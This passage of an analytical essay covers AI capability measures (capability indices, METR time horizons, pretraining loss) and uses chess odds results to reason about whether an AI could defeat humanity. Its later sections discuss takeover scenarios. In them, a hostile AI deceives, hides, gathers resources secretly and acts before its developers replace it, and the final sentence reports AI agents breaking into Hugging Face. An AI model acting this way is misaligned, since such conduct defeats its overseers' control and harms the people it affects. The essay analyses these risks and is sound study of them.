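- $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, a standard set of test questions. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
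- $a_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

The analyst takes a table of models' benchmark scores, usually with many gaps, and looks for the values of $C$, $D$ and $a$ that best reproduce those scores. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explain that the method can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks and puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. Benchmarks that have some models in common form a chain, so the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single test suits both.

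The units are a convention. Predictions stay the same if the analyst adds the same constant to every $C$ and $D$, as with Elo ratings, or doubles every $C$ and $D$ while halving every $a$. The analyst therefore has to fix two values arbitrarily. Epoch AI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (2025) a score of 150, so one point on the index is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Neither anchor is a person, and no particular score marks a threshold.

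Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led the index in late 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. On this index, the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is four-fifths as large as the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. But an index built only from software benchmarks puts Astra at 164 and Fable 5.1 at 167. Which model is ahead depends on the mix of tests, as it does whenever models' abilities are uneven.

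Anthropic, which makes Claude, maintains its own version with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because few tests link the internal and external data. Two indices can therefore use the same formula and produce similar-looking numbers on different scales, as the chess engine lists do.

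People could get scores on such an index by taking the tests. A person who answered half the questions on a benchmark of difficulty 140 would score 140. A large team with plenty of time and a library might get nearly everything right, and its estimated capability would then have no clear upper limit.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR first has people with relevant experience attempt a set of tasks, mainly in software, and takes the average time of the successful attempts. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results:

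$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $t$ equals $h$, the model's chance of success is one half. Both $t$ and $h$ are measured in human working time, and the AI may finish in far less.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

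A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks that take a person about three working days, which would be unacceptable for an employee in most jobs. If $\beta$ is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 5.4 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 8 minutes. Any comparison with people therefore depends heavily on the chosen success rate.

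The results were weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet the summary also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Models could pass the bar without producing a useful design only if the bar was set lower than usefulness. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such judgement-based tasks to remain hard to establish.

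### How far to trust the hours

METR fits its curve as if the human time for each task were known exactly, although people differ widely and some tasks have only a few successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis in November 2026 with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times for all tasks were wrong in the same direction by as much as the typical spread between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

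Both findings follow from the logarithms in the formula. If METR's testers are all twice as fast as typical experts, every recorded time is half what it should be, and so is every horizon. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves down and its slope doesn't change. The slope would change if the ratio of typical experts' times to recorded times grew with task length. METR may have found stronger people for its harder tasks, for example, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. If typical experts' times grew as the 1.1th power of the recorded times, horizons would double every 3.3 months instead of every 3.6.

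ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's averages include only people who finished, so a task that most testers failed can look as short as one that everyone completed. This understates the AI's ability relative to people.

The doubling time is less robust when the tasks change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though many of the tasks were the same. METR suggested that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. There is no agreed list of tasks from which to draw a fair sample.

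Ramez Naam (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the horizons predicted from the same models' index scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models at the start of September 2026, Naam reconstructs a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure must be about 12 minutes.

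Part of this difference comes from Naam's comparison, in which the larger figures are converted from index scores rather than measured by METR. Naam also discusses the objection that real work includes requests nobody could fulfil. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% were impossible, it could never reach 80% at any length. Still, Newsroom America says that OpenAI reported weaker performance on tasks from its employees than on METR's original set. The gap between tidy tests and ordinary work is probably real, but the factor of 133 is a poor guide to its size.

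Even a perfectly accurate horizon would compare an AI with one person at a time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. These workers do most of their long projects with colleagues, who answer questions, notice mistakes and change the plan. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, so the horizon doesn't measure how well an AI would work with colleagues, or how well a team of people would do on the same tasks.

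### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that requires no test questions. A language model starts its training, a stage called pretraining, by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token $x_i$ that actually came next, averaged over $N$ tokens of text. Lower is better. The perplexity is $e^L$, so a loss of 0.90 is a perplexity of about 2.5. A model with that loss is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens.

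In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods for building AI draw on intelligence that comes from this one process. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it, and Pachocki sees progress in compression as the key to progress in AI. The article proposes that AI developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

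OpenAI also published pretraining losses for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came almost three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI had little held-out text to test on.

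Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but argues that it's inadequate as the basis for a limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for behaviour such as solving problems and writing working code. Loss doesn't register what models gain from this second stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists Kaplan's examples, with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index:

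| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same as the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model.

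These examples show that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, but they are weaker evidence of how much, because the index has its own bias. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted those subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can easily check the answers. An index with many such tests may exaggerate how much o1 gained over GPT-4o in general ability.

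Losses from different companies are also hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, so the second model looks much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by words or characters would solve this, but the companies would still be testing their models on different text.

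We also don't know what a given loss means in practice. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Language models became better than people at guessing the next token long before they could do most of the work that people do, so we can learn almost nothing about the capability gap from the loss at which a model overtakes people.

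### When the tests run out of hard items

A test can separate two models only if at least one of them still makes mistakes. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope $a$ of 0.1, models with capabilities of 140 and 150 would score 27% and 50%. Models with capabilities of 180 and 190 would score 95% and 98%, so the same ten-point gap in capability would produce a difference of only three percentage points. If the answer key is wrong for a few questions in every hundred, as often happens, the test can no longer separate the two stronger models, and researchers call it saturated.

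Time horizons have the same problem, and it became acute in early 2026. METR's set contained 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The interval was so wide that the model's horizon could already have been far above that forecast or less than a quarter of it.

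A simplified example shows why the upper end of such an interval is so uncertain. Suppose a test has ten tasks of 16 hours each, and $\beta$ is again 0.6. A model that completes eight of them has an estimated horizon of 79 hours. If it completes nine, the estimate is 202 hours. If it completes all ten, the estimate has no upper limit. A single lucky or unlucky run can therefore change the estimate by more than a factor of two.

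In April, Timothy B. Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR kept it useful by adding harder tasks, as the November results show, but each extension takes more work than the last. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of work. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model that could just manage half of those tasks would be followed a year later by one with a horizon of more than 300 hours.

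Money can't solve the problem for tasks that no human can do. METR needs people to finish a task before it can measure the task's length, and an examiner needs to know the right answer before marking a question. Some tests avoid this because checking is easier than solving. A computer can check a formal proof that nobody could have written, and two programs can play Go at a level no human can follow. Such tests can rank superhuman AIs, but people would score zero on all of them, so we could tell that the AI is ahead but not by how much.

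### Order without distance

Lewis (August 2026) argued in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a good vertical axis. To say that a new model is a "big leap", or that progress is speeding up, one needs an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement. Benchmark scores don't form such a scale. If a system were attempting scientific breakthroughs, raising its success rate from 0% to 1% would change the world, while raising it from 80% to 81% would hardly matter. On a test of simple arithmetic, the last few points might matter most, because a calculator that makes mistakes is of little use.

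Lewis accepts that benchmarks usually rank models correctly. A model with a higher score is probably better at whatever the benchmark tests, even if nobody can say how much better.

This objection also applies to capability indices and time horizons. An index has evenly spaced units only if one accepts its logistic formula. As Felten pointed out for Elo ratings, one could exponentiate every score and, with a matching change to the formula, get the same predictions. Time horizons are measured in hours, which aren't a natural unit of capability. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may take a very different kind of improvement from going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks.

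From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models barely improved in loss, while their time horizons grew from a few minutes to several hours. Both results can be accurate, but neither measures how much "capability" grew.

The numbers still have some use despite Lewis's argument. Like a gap in Elo ratings, they give predictions that people can check. A difference on the index predicts scores on other benchmarks, and a horizon predicts success on similar tasks. But none of these instruments predicts who would win a conflict, and most don't include an opponent. A lead of 30 index points over some group of people would therefore be evidence of an advantage, but nobody could say whether the advantage was small or overwhelming.

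### Placing humanity on these scales

Time horizons are the measure most often extended to large human efforts, because the work of many people can also be counted in hours. At 2,000 hours a year, the ten-year project that Genewein and colleagues imagine for 20,000 experts would take 400 million hours, or about 15 million times the best current horizon. Reaching that length would take about 24 doublings, or roughly seven years at 3.6 months each. An error of a factor of 2.3 in today's horizon would change the date by only about four months.

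The calculation looks robust, but it isn't a forecast of when an AI would match humanity. It assumes that a trend in tasks of up to a few days continues through tasks millions of times longer, too long for anyone to time. It also treats a project for 20,000 people as a very long task for one person, who would lack the others' specialised knowledge. And the AI at the end of the trend would succeed only half the time, less often than Genewein and colleagues require.

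AIs working together could also complete projects much longer than a single model's horizon. Humans complete large projects by dividing them into pieces that individuals can do in a few days. If thousands of copies of an AI could divide up a project as well as humans do, check each other's work and combine the results, a horizon of 27 hours might be enough for many large projects. The limit would then be how well the copies coordinated, which a single model's horizon doesn't measure.

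The most direct comparison with humanity as a whole comes from problems that people have already tried and failed to solve. If an AI proves a theorem that mathematicians have tried to prove for decades, it has done something that none of them could do with the time and tools they had. Nobody has to recruit a human team or estimate how long people would have taken, and a computer can check the proof. But only a few hundred people may ever have worked seriously on the theorem, and measuring the size of the gap would require knowing whether they were a month or a century away from a proof.

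## Turning a difference in skill into odds of winning

Knowing exactly how much more skilled an AI is than the people opposing it wouldn't be enough to work out its odds of winning a conflict. The same difference in skill can make one contest nearly even and the outcome of another nearly certain, because the odds also depend on how much luck the contest involves, how many decisions it takes, whether it can end in a draw, and what resources each side has.

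### Chance and the number of decisions

Take two contestants who play a series of rounds. The better one wins each round with probability 0.55, whatever happened in the others, and whoever wins the most rounds wins the contest. If the number of rounds $n$ is odd, the favourite's chance is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,0.55^{k}\,0.45^{\,n-k}$$

| Rounds | Favourite's chance of winning the contest | Elo gap with the same odds |
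|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 35 |
| 11 | 63% | 95 |
| 101 | 84% | 290 |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 1,250 |

Each contestant's skill is the same in every row. The favourite's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, from 10 rounds in a contest of 101 to 100 in a contest of 1,001, but the typical random swing in the lead grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, from about 10 rounds to about 32.

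Someone who thinks a superhuman AI would surely win could therefore base the argument on a small edge, provided the conflict involved many separate decisions. An AI might also make more decisions than people do. A commenter on titotal's post about chess points out that a faster chess player still has to wait for its turn, whereas in a real conflict a fast AI could act a thousand times for every human action.

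But the formula treats the rounds as independent, and decisions in a real conflict rarely are, because each side tends to base its choices on the same beliefs. Suppose the AI's plan assumes people will react in a certain way, and this assumption is 80% likely to be right. The AI wins 60% of rounds if it is right and 35% if it is wrong, so the average is still 55%. Yet the AI's chance of winning a majority is now 78% over 101 rounds and 80% over 1,001. Playing more rounds doesn't raise it further, because a wrong assumption affects every round unless the AI notices the mistake in time and changes the plan.

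Rounds also affect later rounds. A side that loses its data centres in the first round may not get to play the other hundred.

Luck can also decide a whole contest. Suppose an event outside anyone's control decides 20% of contests, favouring each side equally often. A contestant that would otherwise win 99% of the time, which in chess takes a lead of about 800 points, would then win only 89% of the time, as if its lead were about 370. Another of titotal's commenters compares a struggle for world domination to forecasting the weather a year ahead, where a much cleverer forecaster would do hardly any better on a single attempt. Some tasks probably are like that, but a skilled contestant can often choose a plan that relies less on luck, as a winning chess player does by avoiding complications.

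ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) describes how Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, a young Thai player, beat Andrey Esipenko, an elite grandmaster whose rating has exceeded 2700. Under the Elo formula, a player rated about 840 points below an opponent should score about 0.8% of the available points. Upsets this unlikely happen regularly over thousands of games, so this one doesn't contradict the formula. But if a conflict happens only once, its only result could be an upset.

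### Draws and perfect play

Anyone who has learned noughts and crosses can draw every game against any AI, because skill beyond a low threshold has no effect. Larger games leave more room for differences in skill. In Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, the gap between random and perfect play grew by hundreds of rating points with each step up in board size.

Several of titotal's commenters extend this to the world as a whole. Because the world offers far more possible actions than chess, they expect perfect play to be far above human level and even a modest advantage in intelligence to be decisive. It is plausible that perfect play is far above human level, but a particular AI might be nowhere near perfect. Missing information also limits what intelligence can achieve. One commenter doubts that any amount of calculation would reveal the positions of every nuclear submarine.

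Jones also found that in Hex, a program trained with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two thirds of their games, as long as both programs played well above random and well below perfect. The odds would be the same if each player drew one random number for every unit of computing power and the highest number won. Under that rule, a player with ten times as much computing power would win 10 games in 11. Jones suggests that each program may have a pool of strategies that grows with its computing power, and that whichever program picks the better strategy wins. More computing power no longer helps once both programs play perfectly.

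Draws matter because ratings predict points rather than wins. If the stronger side scores 75%, it might win three games in four, or win half and draw the rest. The weaker side loses 75% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. If a draw meant that humanity kept control of its own future, this difference would matter a great deal. But outside chess a draw needn't be final, since a truce that gave an AI time to become stronger might only postpone a defeat.

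### Skill measured in missing pieces

In the nineteenth century, strong chess players often gave weaker ones a handicap by removing one of their own pieces before the game. People graded amateurs by the handicap they needed against a master, so an amateur who needed a rook was a "rook player". A handicap expresses a difference in skill in terms of resources. Two contestants can find the right handicap by adjusting the material until their results are even, without a formula or a chain of other opponents.

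titotal used handicaps to ask how much extra material an amateur needs to beat Stockfish. titotal estimated their own strength at about 1100 on FIDE's scale, and Stockfish 14's rating was 3549. On equal terms, Elo's formula put titotal's chance at about 1 in 1.3 million. With extra material, the results were very different:

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | titotal's wins | 95% confidence interval for the win rate |
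|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 9 (90%) | 56% to 99.7% |
| Both bishops | 4 | 2 (50%) | 7% to 93% |
| Rook | About 50 | 1 (2%) | 0.05% to 11% |
| Knight | A few | 0 | Too few games |

The intervals are very wide, especially for the four games with two bishops. The 2% is also probably a little too high, because titotal stopped playing at rook odds after the first win.

titotal won by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, the side with the extra queen starts with 39 points against 30. After both players have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the lead is 27 to 18, and the engine has few pieces left with which to set traps.

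An extra rook helped much less than an extra pair of bishops, although standard piece values put them only one point apart. The rook starts in a corner and does little until late in the game, so titotal was in effect playing the opening against Stockfish on equal terms. Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead by the time the rook could join in. Extra resources may therefore come too late to help if a side can't use them early.

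titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought it pointless to discuss the details of such a fight, because nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replied that the same reasoning would "prove" that Stockfish could win without its queen, which it couldn't. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have an advantage much larger than a queen.

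This is a good reply to Miles's argument as stated, because it shows that superior skill alone doesn't guarantee a win. It leaves open how large an advantage people would need. titotal admits that secrecy, betrayal and new technology would all help the more intelligent side, and that 30% more people would certainly not be enough.

### Playing against people instead of perfect opponents

Many readers thought titotal had tested the wrong kind of engine. Stockfish chooses its moves assuming that the opponent will find the best replies. Against perfect replies, a side without a queen loses whatever it does, so Stockfish looks for the move that loses most slowly. A strong human in the same position would complicate the game and wait for mistakes. Commenters mention Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best grandmasters, who reached an online rating of 2500 while giving up his queen early in every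 game.

Suppose an engine is losing and has two possible moves. One is a quiet move with an expected score of 5%. The other sets a trap. If the opponent finds the right reply, the engine scores nothing. Otherwise the game becomes even, and the engine's expected score is 50%. An engine that assumes perfect replies values the trap at zero and plays the quiet move. But if people miss the right reply 40% of the time, the trap's expected score is $0.4 \times 0.5$, or 20%, four times that of the quiet move.

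*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* makes a similar comparison with rock, paper, scissors. A player who chooses at random can't lose on average to anyone, but takes only half the points even from someone who always plays rock. To do better, the player has to choose paper more often, which an alert opponent can exploit by switching to scissors. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, takes the same kind of risk when it gives odds. It avoids exchanges even if that worsens its position and steers the game into pawn formations that people have rarely seen.

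Leela's developers reached this style in stages. At first they used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine expect weaker play from its opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that the version without a queen had a Lichess rapid rating of about 1800. The network still misjudged positions unlike those in its training. For example, with the bishops missing, it often played as if they were still on the board.

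They then trained new networks specifically for odds games. In the training games, described in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), the older version of Leela played without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human players. The new network could learn from these games both how to play without a knight and which positions such players tend to mishandle. Later networks specialised in other handicaps. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the specialised networks were much stronger than using contempt alone. It's hard to tell how much of the gain came from each lesson, because the network learned both from the same games.

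Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed the engine's search instead. On its own turns, the engine looks for the strongest move as usual. On the opponent's turns, it also begins by concentrating on the replies that look best. After a small number of tries, however, it freezes the proportions in which it has considered each reply, and from then on it picks replies at random in those proportions. Plausible mistakes therefore stay in the calculation, whereas an ordinary search gradually drops them. Joshi played both versions without a queen against the same opponent:

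| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, examining more positions eventually made the engine worse at odds chess, because it found the answers to its own traps and stopped setting them. The same extra search would have made it stronger in normal chess, so an engine's normal rating poorly predicts how large a material handicap it can overcome. Joshi reports that the new search also raised the ratings of Leela's odds bots by about 150 points in online games against people.

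KataGo's main developer describes a different approach in the comments on titotal's post. In some of KataGo's training games, one side can examine up to eight times as many positions as the other, and both sides know it. The stronger side learns to prefer positions in which a weaker player is likely to make mistakes. Since both sides use the same network, any specific trick soon stops working, which favours more general methods. An engine can therefore learn some of the skill of exploiting weaker opponents without imitating human games.

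### What trained engines can give away

The largest test at slow speeds took place at a chess club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that 19 strong players had 90 minutes each per game, plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers, with up to 12 games at once on one machine. Leela played 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. It scored 71% of the points against players with an average rating of 2166, which corresponds to a rating of 2321. Against titled players it performed at 2417, about the level of an International Master.

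In all five human wins, the player scored at least 97% for accuracy on Lichess, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some players scored 90% to 92% and lost. Leela typically reduced the deficit gradually until one serious human error made the game close. Most of the players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings, so the figures may understate how well Leela did.

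Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs many of the games on his own computers, organised a public challenge on Lichess in early 2026, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela played without its queen and its opponent without one knight, and the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games would win $300. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman gave them an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong, who has a FIDE blitz rating over 2700, eventually won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. He had a losing record on his first day and said that practice against a similar bot had helped. None of the other grandmasters came close to an even score.

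Other matches help to fill in the picture. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports three that Nakamura played at different odds, and *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* gives the result of a slower one:

| Missing from Leela's side | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
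| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | Classical | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet, faster than blitz | Drawn match |

Time to think makes a very large difference. Without a rook, Leela performed at 2909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, but at 2321 in the slower games in Jerusalem. The Jerusalem report concludes that the slower pace lowered Leela's performance by about 600 points. Some of that drop is probably due to the choice of opponents, since Leela does better against stronger players, who are less willing to accept an early draw. The difference is about 490 points if we count only the titled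 players in Jerusalem.

From this, the report estimates that at classical speeds a human rated about 2600 would have an even match against the engine playing without a knight, and a human rated about 2400 would have one against it playing without a rook. Benjamin, who is rated somewhat below 2500, narrowly won his match at knight odds, so the 2600 estimate may be too high, though eight games are too few to be sure.

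### The price of a pawn

The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses Kaufman's rule of thumb that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. The post rates AlphaZero at about 3500 and estimates that removing its queen would lower that to about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily. If a queen is worth nine pawns, the rule gives 1700 instead, but the conclusion is the same.

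We can compare this prediction with what engines have done without a queen. titotal's 90% score puts Stockfish about 380 points below titotal, at around 720. For Leela, the calculation below uses 3500 as the full-strength rating:

| Engine without its queen | Effective rating | Cost per point of material |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14, from titotal's ten games | 720 | 315 |
| AlphaZero, by the rule of thumb | 1700 | 200 |
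| Leela with contempt only, rapid games | 1800 | 189 |
| Leela in late 2024, slowest to fastest games | 2000 to 2700 | 167 to 89 |

The last row comes from Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). The ratings belong to different pools, so the estimates of what each handicap is worth are only rough. They still show that the same extra queen was worth far less against an engine trained to beat people than against Stockfish, because such an engine exploits the mistakes people tend to make. By December 2025, a player needed to be close to International Master strength to break even in blitz against Leela playing without its queen.

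The rule of thumb therefore gave the wrong rating, but the forum post's conclusion about grandmasters probably still holds in slow games. If an International Master can match Leela when Leela plays without a rook, a grandmaster should beat it when it plays without a queen.

How many rating points extra material is worth also depends on who receives it. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to someone near International Master level, 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weak players soon lose a piece by mistake, so an extra one does them little good. This explains why titotal's father, a strong club player, could give up his queen and still beat titotal as a child, while Stockfish couldn't do the same against titotal as an adult.

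No single rate can cover every handicap. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* gives a rate of only 70 rating points per point of material across the handicaps it offers. If that rate also applied to the first missing piece, giving Leela back its knight would raise its rating from about 2600 to only 2810, below Carlsen's peak. The first missing piece must therefore lower Leela's rating much more than later ones do. As the handicap grows, Leela's evenly matched opponents get weaker, and weaker opponents make less use of each extra piece.

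Thinking time can also be converted into material. At 70 rating points for each point of material, the 490-point difference between Leela's blitz and classical results equals about seven points of material, more than a rook. People facing a more skilled opponent might gain as much from more time to think as from more pieces.

### Handicaps where resources change hands

We could in principle describe the capability gap in the same way. One AI might have an even chance of defeating humanity if it started with 1% of the world's resources, while a more capable AI might need only 0.01%. The share an AI needs for an even chance would describe the gap without putting intelligence on any scale.

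It would still require a way to add up chips, money, soldiers and allies. Chess players can estimate the value of a rook from many thousands of games. Political scientists have built measures of national power, but they have no similar record for an AI's resources. It is also unclear what counts as a resource. One of titotal's readers counts an AI's knowledge of almost everything people have written as a large resource advantage. Another notes that legal ownership may mean little in a conflict, where what matters is who can use the resource.

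A more basic difference is that a side that begins a conflict with few resources can try to get more, whereas chess players can't buy pieces, build them or persuade them to change sides. The result then depends partly on how much each side risks at a time, as a simple model shows.

Suppose that an AI has $a$ units of resources and humanity has $b$. In each round the loser gives the winner one unit, and the AI wins 55% of rounds. They continue until one side has nothing left. The AI's chance of ending up with everything is

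$$\frac{1-(0.45/0.55)^{a}}{1-(0.45/0.55)^{a+b}}$$

If the AI starts with 10 units and humanity with 630, the AI's chance is 87%. Humanity's 63-fold advantage hardly helps, because the AI is in danger only while it is small. If it started with one unit, its chance would be 18%.

Now suppose that humanity can make the AI bet everything it has in every round, and humanity matches the bet. To win all 640 units, the AI must double its holdings six times in a row, which has a probability of $0.55^6$, or 2.8%. Skill and starting resources are the same as before, so the change in odds comes entirely from the size of the stakes.

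titotal imagines something like the second case, in which people discover a hostile AI early and all the world's armies act against it while it still depends on human electricity and servers. Many of the replies imagine the first. One commenter writes that a smarter side with fewer resources would cooperate, make alliances, deceive, hide and gather resources in secret. On this view, it is implausible that such an AI would go to war while it was weak, because even a human in its place could think of a better plan.

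That is a strong objection to using a fixed handicap to forecast a war, but it doesn't show that the AI could always wait. People might discover it, or it might act before it was ready because it expected its developers to replace it soon. The number of units it held at that moment would then matter a great deal.

One side can also gain resources without the other losing any. If an AI started with a thousandth of humanity's resources and doubled them every two months while humanity's stayed the same, it would catch up in about 20 months, and a handicap measured at the start would by then be badly out of date.

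### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the risk from AI depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. Human power has grown through cumulative culture, not better brains. An AI's power would depend partly on what people allow it to control, and people can limit that without understanding how the AI thinks.

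Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to have only a small lead over trained people in some of the skills that might bring power, such as forecasting world events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits accuracy in such tasks and that humans are already near the limit, which is the argument about ceilings again.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes a related argument from physics. Any AI, however clever, would need equipment to collect and transport energy. To design a fusion power plant, it would have to run experiments and improve its designs step by step, because even very good simulations would be imperfect. Better planning could reduce the number of experiments, but each one would still take time and materials.

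The usual reply is that intelligence can acquire resources. The history that Narayanan and Kapoor use also supports this reply, since people had to invent their tools and institutions before they could benefit from them. That took many thousands of years, but an AI would inherit much of the result. It might also get access that nobody meant to give it, as the OpenAI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

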